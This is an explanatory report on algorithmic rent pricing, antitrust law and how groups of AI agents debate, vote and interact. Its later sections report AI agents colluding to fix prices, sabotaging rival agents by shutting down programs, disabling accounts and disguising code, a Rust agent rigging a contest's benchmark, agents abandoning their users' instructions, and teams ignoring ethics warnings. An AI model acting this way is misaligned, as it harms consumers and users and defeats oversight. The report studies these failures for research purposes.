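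A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. Four landlords had also settled with the Justice Department by July, according to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*. In September the department proposed a settlement with a fifth, Pinnacle. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a stricter rule on training, which bars Pinnacle from using any outside pricing product trained on other companies' data.

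Other cases against RealPage continue. Its settlement with the Justice Department doesn't end North Carolina's own claims, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. RealPage has argued that the settlement makes the states' antitrust claims moot, but a group of states disputes this, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In the District of Columbia, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for a jury trial, as Monterose (2026) reported in *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

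Renters brought their own lawsuits, which courts combined in Tennessee. On 15 October 2026, the judge approved settlements in which 41 landlords will pay $359.9 million, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The landlords deny breaking the law. Realtid reports that the deals don't cover RealPage and that the case against it continues, although the headline of Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, suggests that the litigation is over. A further settlement is possible, and Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* reports that the judge has said he would consider the states' objections to its terms.

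The renters' case also showed that older law can be hard to apply to pricing software. Courts treat a straightforward agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, without asking whether it did any harm. For RealPage, the judge chose instead to weigh the software's effects. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists his reasons, including that landlords had adopted the software at different times, hadn't communicated directly and hadn't fully delegated their pricing to it. So being free to reject the software's recommendations helped the landlords legally, even if they often followed them.

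### What California and New York forbid

Some states have responded with laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's AB 325 took effect in January 2026 and applies to every industry. It covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others into adopting the price it recommends. Following a recommendation doesn't by itself break this law if the landlord does so without any agreement or coercion.

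New York's law applies to housing and goes further. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that one part forbids anyone to help landlords agree not to compete, including by running or licensing software that does this. Another part forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function".

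RealPage challenged the second part, and on 29 September 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it. The court thought this part probably restricted protected speech too broadly, because it would apply even to a consultant who collected public rents, analysed them with software and suggested a price. The attorney general has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The order doesn't stop private lawsuits or affect the rest of the law.

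New Jersey's law, which takes effect in July 2027, may be easier to defend because it is limited to the use of competitors' nonpublic information. That limit would also make the law easier to avoid, since software that used only public rents could still give competing landlords the same advice.

### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

The federal settlement and these laws mainly address software that competitors share. Older experiments suggest that separate algorithms can also keep prices high, even without private data.

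In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published simulations in which competing firms each used a program to set prices. The programs used Q-learning, which tries different actions, records the profit from each and gradually chooses the most profitable ones more often. Each program received the previous round's prices but couldn't send messages and had no instruction to collude. The programs learned to set prices above the competitive level.

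The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its price too, and over the next several rounds both returned to the higher level. This suggests the programs had learned to punish undercutting, and hadn't just failed to discover that a lower price would bring in more customers. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a simulated market far simpler than a real one.

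Language models needed far less practice. In a study first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. The instructions were to seek long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, yet the agents quickly set prices above the competitive level. Small changes in wording affected how high prices went, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that they avoided price cuts partly because cuts might start a price war. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are a poor guide to how high newer agents would set prices. They do show that an owner could cause prices to rise above the competitive level with an ordinary instruction to maximise profit.

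Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether separate pricing algorithms learn to cooperate. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms in areas with two competing stations, but not where a station had no competitor. This pattern is what one would expect if the algorithms weakened competition. But in Calder-Wang and Kim's own 2026 results, rents looked coordinated only among landlords who used the same software. This counts slightly against the idea that separate rental algorithms had learned to cooperate, although the data end in 2019, before anyone could have used a modern language model to set rents.

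If landlords did so now, rules about private data might not help much. Lee's agent and Moss's could each look up the other's publicly advertised rent and decide that a price war wasn't worth starting. Regulators would have no shared database to restrict and perhaps no agreement to prosecute. They could still test the agents before landlords used them, by making one cut its rent in a simulated market and seeing whether the other punished it.

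## Panels of AI models that debate before they answer

Taking advice from the same program could lead competing landlords to charge similar rents. A panel of AI models is supposed to avoid that sameness by having several models examine a question and catch one another's mistakes. The board of the sixty flats could give its surveyor's report to five models instead of one, let them discuss it and take a vote. Whether five models are better than one depends largely on whether they make different mistakes.

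### From first answers to a final vote

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own before software picks a final answer. The standard version comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023. One of its examples asks how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

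1. Each agent answers alone. One agent said 225 and another said 595.
2. Software copies each agent's answer and reasoning into the other agents' instructions and asks them to revise. The first agent corrected its number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds, and changed its answer to 560.
3. The agents can repeat this for several rounds. In the next one, the first agent reached 595, the right answer.
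4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins.

The table shows results for three agents and two rounds of debate, using the GPT-3.5 model that then powered ChatGPT.

| Method | Arithmetic | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 75.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

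A simple vote among the agents produced about half of debate's advantage over a single agent. In school maths, debate scored four points higher than the vote, a gap no larger than the margins of error. But Du and colleagues also found cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the panel ended with the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced.

### Most of the gain came from voting

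In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li set out to separate the two effects. They gave five copies of a model seven tests, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine, and compared a vote on the copies' first answers with several forms of debate lasting two, three or five rounds.

| Average over seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
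| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate scored higher than voting on some tests. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and voting scored 82.4%. The difference is five questions out of 272, so it could easily be luck.

Earlier gains from debate may have looked larger partly because of how researchers extracted the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues used the 2023 paper's method of extracting a final answer from each agent's text, debate scored 75.3% on a school maths test and voting scored 67.0%. When they told the agents to write their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. The older method had been marking correct answers as wrong. The original results came from a different model, so this doesn't prove that the method distorted them.

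### Why debate might leave the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why debate might not help. Suppose an agent's belief is a tally, with 7 points for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 70% of the time. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds a point for each. If all five agents have the same 70% chance of being right, the agent can expect 3.5 of the new points to go to the right answer:

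(7 + 5 × 0.7) / (10 + 5) = 10.5 / 15 = 70%

If all five answers in a debate are right, the agent's chance of answering correctly rises to 80%, and if only two are right, it falls to 60%. Averaged over many debates, the chance stays the same. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

The proof covers identical agents that all read one another, and it assumes that they update only by counting answers. That last assumption is the most doubtful, because agents in a debate also read reasons. If a sound calculation persuades more often than a faulty one, average accuracy should rise, as it did with the gems. In the measurements, average accuracy was flat on most tests, with some exceptions. The Qwen agents' average fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds of formal logic, and the Llama agents' average on arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% after one revision.

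The theory implies that debate would help if agents kept right answers more often than wrong ones. To test this, the researchers stopped agents from changing correct answers. This raised the formal logic score after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%, but this method requires knowing the answers beforehand. A more practical rule lets an agent keep its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. That raised Qwen's average in a two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below its average with voting.

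### What independence is worth

Voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose five panellists are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. Exactly three are right 30.9% of the time, exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If all five always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single panellist.

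Debate could therefore make a panel's vote less accurate even if it left each agent's accuracy unchanged. If five independent agents were each right 70% of the time before and after debate, and debate always brought them to a single answer, a vote afterwards would also be right 70% of the time. A vote on their first answers would be right more often.

Real panels fall between these extremes because of correlated errors, the tendency of several models to be wrong on the same questions. A standard formula converts the number of agents, n, into an effective number of independent voices, where r is the average correlation between their errors:

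effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent is right with probability p, the share of n independent agents who are right has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A correlation of r between agents multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is how many independent agents would have the same variance. With r = 0.3, 100 agents count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 3.33 here.

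*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) warns that this number describes how much the average vote varies and doesn't by itself determine how often the majority is right. For example, two panels of 101 agents can differ in how often the majority is right, even if each agent is right 70% of the time and the correlation is about 0.3 in both panels.

- In the first, all the agents copy one shared answer on 30% of questions and answer independently on the rest. The majority is right about 91% of the time.
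- In the second, half the questions are easy and half are misleading. Each agent is right 95% of the time on the easy ones and 45% on the misleading ones. The majority is right only about 58% of the time, which is worse than a single agent.

So a board that knows only the correlation can't tell how accurate its panel will be. It also needs to know whether there are questions that most of the models get wrong.

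### Models from different developers share mistakes

Such questions seem to be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to almost every question that both got wrong.

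Some of this overlap may come from questions with one very plausible wrong answer, or from mistakes in the answer key. The overlap still matters for a panel, because if one model picks a plausible wrong answer, another probably will too.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tests panels more directly. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For example, a model might judge whether "The lift broke on Monday" implies "Nobody used the lift on Tuesday". Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer from 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

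The panel was right on 72.0% of questions and its best member on 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

On two similar tests, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel, because Kohli could identify the best model only after seeing the results. Someone choosing beforehand might have picked the model that scored lowest on the first test, at 64.4% correct. The scoring may also explain part of the correlation, because the models may have shared a reasonable minority reading of questions that divided the 100 people.

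*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports an even lower figure of about 1.6 independent evaluations from five models. But it measured agreement between the models' votes, not between their errors. If all five correctly recognised the same package, they would count as dependent, so 1.6 is probably too low.

### When agents conform

Agents on a panel can become more alike when they read one another's answers. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of up to 30 agents answer questions and then revise their answers over two rounds. They used the variety of each team's answers to measure how many different voices it effectively contained. On hard maths problems, 30 agents that each reviewed only their own work amounted to about 6 voices, while 30 agents that debated amounted to about 1.8.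 On hard multiple-choice questions, debating teams amounted to about 1.2.

Less variety isn't necessarily bad, because a team that unanimously finds the right answer also counts as one voice. On the maths problems, more agents switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong, a net gain of 8 percentage points. But most of the improvement seems to have come from getting a second chance to answer. Reviewing their own work raised agents' accuracy by up to 18 points, and accuracy after debate differed from that after self-review by no more than 3 points. On the maths problems, even reading answers to unrelated questions worked about as well as self-review. The second chance may also explain part of debate's advantage in the 2023 comparison, where the simple vote used unrevised answers.

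Shortening the debate may reduce conformity. Bertalanič and Fortuna predicted that the strength of conformity would depend on the number of peers each agent reads multiplied by the number of rounds, and their measurements closely matched this. Reading four peers once should therefore produce about as much conformity as reading two peers twice. Within the range they tested, however, only mixing different models raised the limit on the number of voices. Most of their agents ran on small, older models, so the exact limits may not hold for current ones.

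The order of speaking could matter too. Choi and colleagues had all agents revise at the same time and left panels that speak in turn to future work. A simple calculation suggests that how much accuracy speaking in turn loses depends on how readily later speakers defer. If five agents would each be right 70% of the time alone, and the last four always copy the first, the panel is also right 70% of the time. If the last three copy only when the first two agree, the panel is right about 82% of the time, close to the 83.7% from a private majority vote. But in the budget experiments by Anthis and colleagues, agents had more influence if they spoke later in a round, the reverse of what copying the first speaker would produce. Collecting first answers privately avoids both problems, at least until the discussion starts.

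### Labelled contributions and recorded dissent

Some designers try to make debate more useful by adding rules. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, March 2026) describes a system in which one agent defines the problem, a second explores options, a third challenges them and a fourth combines ideas.

1. Each agent privately submits its first view.
2. Software merges duplicate proposals and keeps no more than five options.
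3. The agents discuss the options using 14 labelled types of contribution, such as "propose", "challenge" and "update", which means revising one's own position.
4. They revise the options and score the finalists against set criteria.
5. The session ends if one option is clearly ahead, has enough support or faces no serious objection. Otherwise the agents get another round, up to a limit of two.
6. If they reach the limit without settling, fixed rules choose a winner. This happened in about half of the sessions.

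The result includes the chosen option, the unresolved objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the decision. The limits guarantee that the session ends with a decision, which may still be a bad one.

Prakash tested the system on 45 tasks. Another AI model gave the scores in the table below, on a scale from 1 to 10. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number roughly determines the cost.

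| System | All 45 tasks | Combining information (5) | Strong disagreement (5) | Routine (5) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 8.87 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Four agents, best answer chosen by a judge | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.68 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Free debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.24 | 8.58 | 9,458 |
| Structured system | 8.24 | 9.56 | 8.15 | 5.39 | 237,565 |

On the 40 tasks that weren't routine, the structured system beat free debate by 0.95 points, so rules seem to help if agents are going to debate anyway. But a single agent scored higher overall, and the structured system used about 62 times as many tokens. For a board deciding on a $220,000 roof, the single agent's higher score is a better reason to prefer it than its lower cost. If its answer cost a cent, the structured session would cost about 62 cents.

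The structured system beat the single agent only on the tasks that required combining partial information. In theory, these are the tasks where discussion should help most. If only one agent knows that a lift has failed its inspection, the others can't take this into account when they vote privately, and the assumption that all agents start out identical no longer holds. However, there were only five such tasks, and the algorithm gives every agent the same problem statement. The experiment may therefore have tested how well agents combine perspectives on shared material, rather than whether they would share a fact that only one of them had.

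The system could also give too much influence to an agent that is confident and wrong. Before adding up the agents' scores, it multiplies each one by the agent's own ratings of its confidence and the strength of its evidence. Suppose two agents favour the roof with 95% confidence, three favour the pipes with 60% confidence, and everything else is equal. The roof wins by 1.9 to 1.8, although most of the panel preferred the pipes. Prakash didn't add an overconfident agent to see how often this happens. Counting each agent's vote equally would remove the problem, but would also give no extra weight to an agent with a good reason to be sure.

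The structured system wrote a minority report recording dissent in 98% of sessions and the single agent never did, but the single agent listed more objections per task (7.3, against 3.8) and more risks (10.5, against 4.3). It is unclear which rules helped. Removing the special jobs, the labels or the closing procedure didn't significantly change the average score, although those trials covered only 25 tasks.

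### A discussion that people can steer

A board may want to intervene before the agents finish. *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, August 2026) describes a design that lets a person change a budget, challenge an assumption, add evidence or override a recommendation at any point. The software stores the discussion as a network of claims, with links showing which claims depend on which.

Suppose the owners have to spend $100,000 of their $300,000 repair fund on a legal settlement. The roof, at $220,000, is no longer affordable, but the lift and the pipes still are, and the surveyor's findings haven't changed. The software should follow the links from the fund to the conclusions that depend on it, and rerun only the agents responsible for those conclusions. Restarting the whole discussion would repeat work unnecessarily and might change unrelated conclusions by chance.

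Manivannan first tested this on 600 artificial networks, without any language models. The software found every conclusion affected by a change while inspecting only 14.59% of the network. This depended on having a complete record of the links. When 10% of the links were missing, the software found all the affected conclusions in only 60.4% of cases.

The second test was a pilot with AI agents and 12 invented business decisions. A single agent and a panel that started from scratch both produced a valid new decision every time. The selective version did so in six cases and declined to decide in the other six. It had correctly identified what to reconsider, but the agent writing the final recommendation didn't receive enough of the unchanged information to confirm that an option met all the requirements, so declining was safer than guessing. Manivannan proposes passing on more of that information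 but hasn't tested this.

The selective version kept every conclusion that should have stayed the same, which the single agent often failed to do. But no people took part in either test. A program made the changes in a fixed format, so the results don't show whether a board member could steer a discussion by typing an ordinary sentence, or would notice if the software misunderstood her.

### When there is no right answer

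The 70% in the earlier calculations is a chance of being right. If the owners disagree about whether an elderly neighbour's access to her flat matters more than the risk of a burst pipe, there may be no right answer for a larger panel to find. If each of 101 independent agents has a 60% chance of favouring the pipes, the majority will choose the pipes about 98% of the time. The panel's verdict would be very consistent, but that consistency would give the fifth-floor owner no reason to accept it.

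Many disputes over values also involve facts, and panels can help with the facts. The board could ask several models how long the pipes are likely to last, collect their answers privately and check the sources where the models disagree. It should use models from different developers, but shouldn't treat nine matching answers as nine independent opinions.

One of Choi and colleagues' tests came closer to a question of values. Agents saw two AI-written replies and picked the one they thought a person had marked as more helpful and less harmful. Guessing would score 50%. Five Llama agents scored 49.7% by voting and 54.0% with the best form of debate, while three GPT-4 agents scored 56.1% by voting and 55.8% with debate. These differences are too small to favour either method. Even a perfect score would only show that the agents could predict people's recorded choices, which is easier than settling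 a dispute between people who chose differently.

The single agent scored highest on Prakash's tasks with strong disagreement, which had no agreed answer. But the AI judge rated how well each system explained risks and trade-offs. Its scores didn't measure whether the people on the losing side would accept the decision.

Agreement among agents also has to be interpreted differently when the question involves values. Five agents that come to agree that there are 595 gems may have corrected a mistake, but when sixty agents speaking for sixty owners come to agree on the pipes, some owners' objections may have been lost, particularly since AI representatives can sound more alike than the people they represent. Mixing models doesn't solve this, because even a panel drawn from seven developers includes none of the people affected, such as someone who has to climb five flights of stairs.

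Private first statements, minority reports and conditions for reopening a decision could help in such a dispute if the objections come from the owners. In Prakash's system, the objections come from AI agents, one of which is assigned to find fault. That agent's report may contain good arguments, but it isn't evidence that any owner agrees with them.

Manivannan's design refers conflicts over values to a person and forbids the software to settle them by averaging the agents' confidence. It ranks options using weights that people approve, and the agents' votes don't affect the ranking. Suppose the lift scores 10 for access and 2 for preventing damage, while the pipes score 0 and 9. An owner who gives access 60% of the weight should prefer the lift, by 6.8 to 3.6. An owner who gives it 20% should prefer the pipes, by 7.2 to 3.6. The software can calculate the weight at which the choice changes,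 about 41% for access, but the owners still have to agree on the weight to use or vote on it.

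## Groups of agents that interact without people

Agents may deal with one another while nobody watches, and then they need conventions, which are arbitrary practices that work because everyone follows them. For example, the agents for sixty flats could label a leak "urgent" or "priority", as long as they all use the same word. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of language models could settle on a shared name without a leader or a vote.

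### How a shared name spreads

The experiment was a naming game, usually played by 24 copies of one model.

1. Software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees the same ten letters in its own shuffled order, and picks one without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they don't, both lose 50.
4. The software adds both choices and the score to each agent's memory, which covers its last five meetings.

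The instructions described a game between two players and did not mention a group. Groups of all four models tested still came to use a single letter, as did larger groups of up to 200 agents.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents almost always repeated their letter if they matched in their first meeting and switched if they didn't. If both agents switch when a Q meets an M, the group still has the same number of each, so switching alone can't produce agreement. But an earlier match makes an agent less likely to switch. After failing to match with M, a Llama 3.1 agent kept M 0.5% of the time if that was its only meeting, and 16% of the time if it had matched on M once before. A common letter produces more matches, so more agents keep it, which probably helps it take over.

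### A preference that appears only in the group

If agents had no preference between Q and M, each letter should win about half the games. Llama 3 agents with empty memories picked M 48.7% of the time, which is consistent with no preference, yet all 40 of their groups settled on M. So did all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents and 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 agents. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents chose M in 26 of 40 games. If both letters were equally likely to win, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence for a bias in that model is weak.

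The bias comes from how agents react to what they have seen. After two failed meetings, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 85% of the time if its latest partner had played M, but chose Q 45% of the time if its latest partner had played Q. Each extra M then enters another agent's memory, so a small difference in reactions can decide what the whole group does.

Testing only each agent's first choice would miss this bias. The choice of letter is harmless, but in the same way agents might settle on which roofer to call first. The experiments used only arbitrary labels, so they can't show how strong the bias would be when the options really differ.

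### How many agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then started groups with one letter already in use and introduced agents that always played the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to switch the rest to their letter.

| Model | Agents in group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
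| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

An earlier experiment with people found that a committed minority could change a group's convention once it reached about 25% of the group. This threshold differs between models and can depend on which letter the group already uses. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 groups gave up M only when two-thirds of the agents were committed to Q. The researchers ran each test only ten times, or three times for Llama 3, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

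Newer models also vary widely in the share of committed agents needed to change a convention. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two models changed convention when 20% of agents were committed to another name, and five needed 30% or more. Two did not change at any share tested, and two others never formed a convention.

The same paper shows that agents can agree on a convention without learning it from one another. In five models, the agents matched in every one of the first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list, because they shared a habit of choosing it. Ashery and colleagues had prevented this by shuffling the list separately for each agent. Outside an experiment, sixty agents might well read the same list in the same order, and whoever wrote the list could then determine what they agreed on.

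Real groups would also mix models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in naming games with models from seven families, the stronger model's convention takes over. Language models tend to repeat whatever is most common in their memory, and this tendency is stronger in larger models. In Project Deal, a stronger model got its principal better prices. In a mixed group, a stronger model might also set the practices that other people's agents adopt.

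### Claude agents as peers

Agreeing on a letter is easy because the agents all want to match and don't care which letter they pick. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes harder tests, in which Claude agents worked as equals.

The best results came from a task that the agents could easily divide. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the areas both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

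Agents did worse when their work overlapped. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference.

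Agents built on the same model also tended to make the same choice at the same time. In one early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of the code the same name. This can cause problems when agents share something scarce. In another test, agents that needed a shared system to run their jobs sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117.

### Votes that missed the decisive fact

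Anthropic also tested whether groups could combine information scattered among their members. Suppose four agents must choose between two roofers. All four know the first roofer is cheaper, but only one knows that roofer's last three roofs leaked. If that agent doesn't mention the leaks, or the others ignore them, the group hires the wrong roofer.

Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 such tests. Groups of other Claude models scored only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%. Guessing would score 50%, so most models did worse than guessing when they discussed and voted. These tests are better evidence than Prakash's five tasks on combining information, because the agents actually started with different facts.

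Telling agents to trust one another more might not help. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. When one agent contradicts the rest, the others need to believe it if it has important news and doubt it if it is lying, but they can't tell which by counting the agents on each side.

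### Agents that kept prices high

Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximise its own profit. The agents began to collude over a private channel almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When they could not send messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Anthropic gives no rate for this, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, counted how often it happened in a similar market. Three sellers, each with a cost of 10, set prices for ten rounds and could message one another. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions favoured long-term returns, and in three of five when the instructions also gave the sellers a patient personality. Five runs of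 each are too few to show which wording is riskier. The researchers also counted any upward trend in prices as collusion, which may be too broad.

Agents can also collude by doing each other favours. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, agents A, B and C shared a processor that was cheap for 20 hours. Each needed it for six hours and later for four more. An agent that had finished a job could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A used this power and never chose B. When the favour was free, A and C tended to alternate, which used up all 20 cheap hours (6 + 6 + 4 + 4) and left B unable to finish. Charging $80 for each favour made this less common. A check for rule-breaking would have missed the collusion because A and C broke no rules.

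### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The most serious failures in Anthropic's testing came when three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. When the copies interfered with one another's work, all the models soon treated the interference as deliberate and responded with sabotage. Agents shut down rival programs, disabled other agents' accounts and disguised their own code.

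Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Even in runs that ended in a truce, Mythos agents sometimes locked the others out first. In many of the successful runs, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but no user had agreed to the contest. If three owners each told an agent to secure a different repair, two of the owners could lose in the same way without being consulted.

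In July 2026, many OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Public evidence suggests that the group made the individual agents' failures worse, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

### Simulated companies with higher business scores and lower ethics scores

Agents can also behave badly when they share a goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model. Five of the eight researchers worked at Anthropic.

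Ten tasks asked for a consulting proposal, for example on how to raise a regional bank's profits. The researchers based the tasks on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In the teams, agents playing managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails. The single agent received a list of the same roles, with instructions to simulate their discussion before writing. AI judges gave each proposal a score for business value and an ethics score, which measured how well it followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude.

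Two more tasks involved writing software that was run on test data. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other selected which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

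| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused more of the consulting tasks than teams did, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score. The refusals explain only about a fifth of Opus 4.1's ethics gap. Without them, single agents still led teams by 2.27 points on the judges' original scale from 1 to 7. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also gave teams a lower score than single agents, 0.38 compared with 0.72.

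The transcripts suggest two reasons. Dividing the work gave some agents such narrow jobs that they never considered who might be harmed. An agent preparing financial projections for the bank, for instance, might not think about discrimination against borrowers. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent that had built a balanced ranking system approved another agent's plan to maximise false stories.

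The gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings with Opus 4.5, and there was no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini struggled even to send emails in the right format, so its results are weak evidence of what a capable team would do. For the teams that did show the gap, changing the organisation's structure made little difference across 90 versions.

### Majorities, experts and summarisers

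Huang and colleagues found that an agent with the final say could also fail to use good advice. In one experiment, seven agents gathered popular news sources, three checked specialist sources, and a summarising agent then judged whether a story was true. The story was false, and the summarising agent reached the wrong verdict in six of ten runs.

A short note calling one agent highly experienced had a larger effect. Five agents handled a medical case in turn. The second produced the correct treatment plan, and the third, playing a senior doctor, recommended a worse one. The last two agents always kept the correct plan if their instructions didn't mention the doctor's status. When the instructions called the doctor highly experienced, the last two agents chose the worse plan in all ten runs, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be wrong.

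Huang and colleagues also had three agents plan a festival together, each with instructions based on different cultural values. After each round, a summarising agent described the conflicts and scored progress towards an agreement from 0 to 10, with 8 counting as success. Passive summarising wasn't enough to break a deadlock, and the researchers argue that such groups need a way to arbitrate.

A summariser that proposed compromises would be closer to a mediator like the Habermas Machine. But people ranked the Habermas Machine's drafts. In this experiment, the only measure of agreement was the summariser's own score, so it would be grading its own compromise.

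### Moltbook, a message board for agents

Moltbook, a message board that opened on 28 January 2026, is probably the largest public example of agents talking to one another. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Posts about machine consciousness, a new religion and hostility to humanity made news around the world.

People were more involved in Moltbook than it appeared. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that an unsecured database revealed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The database also let people post as any agent.

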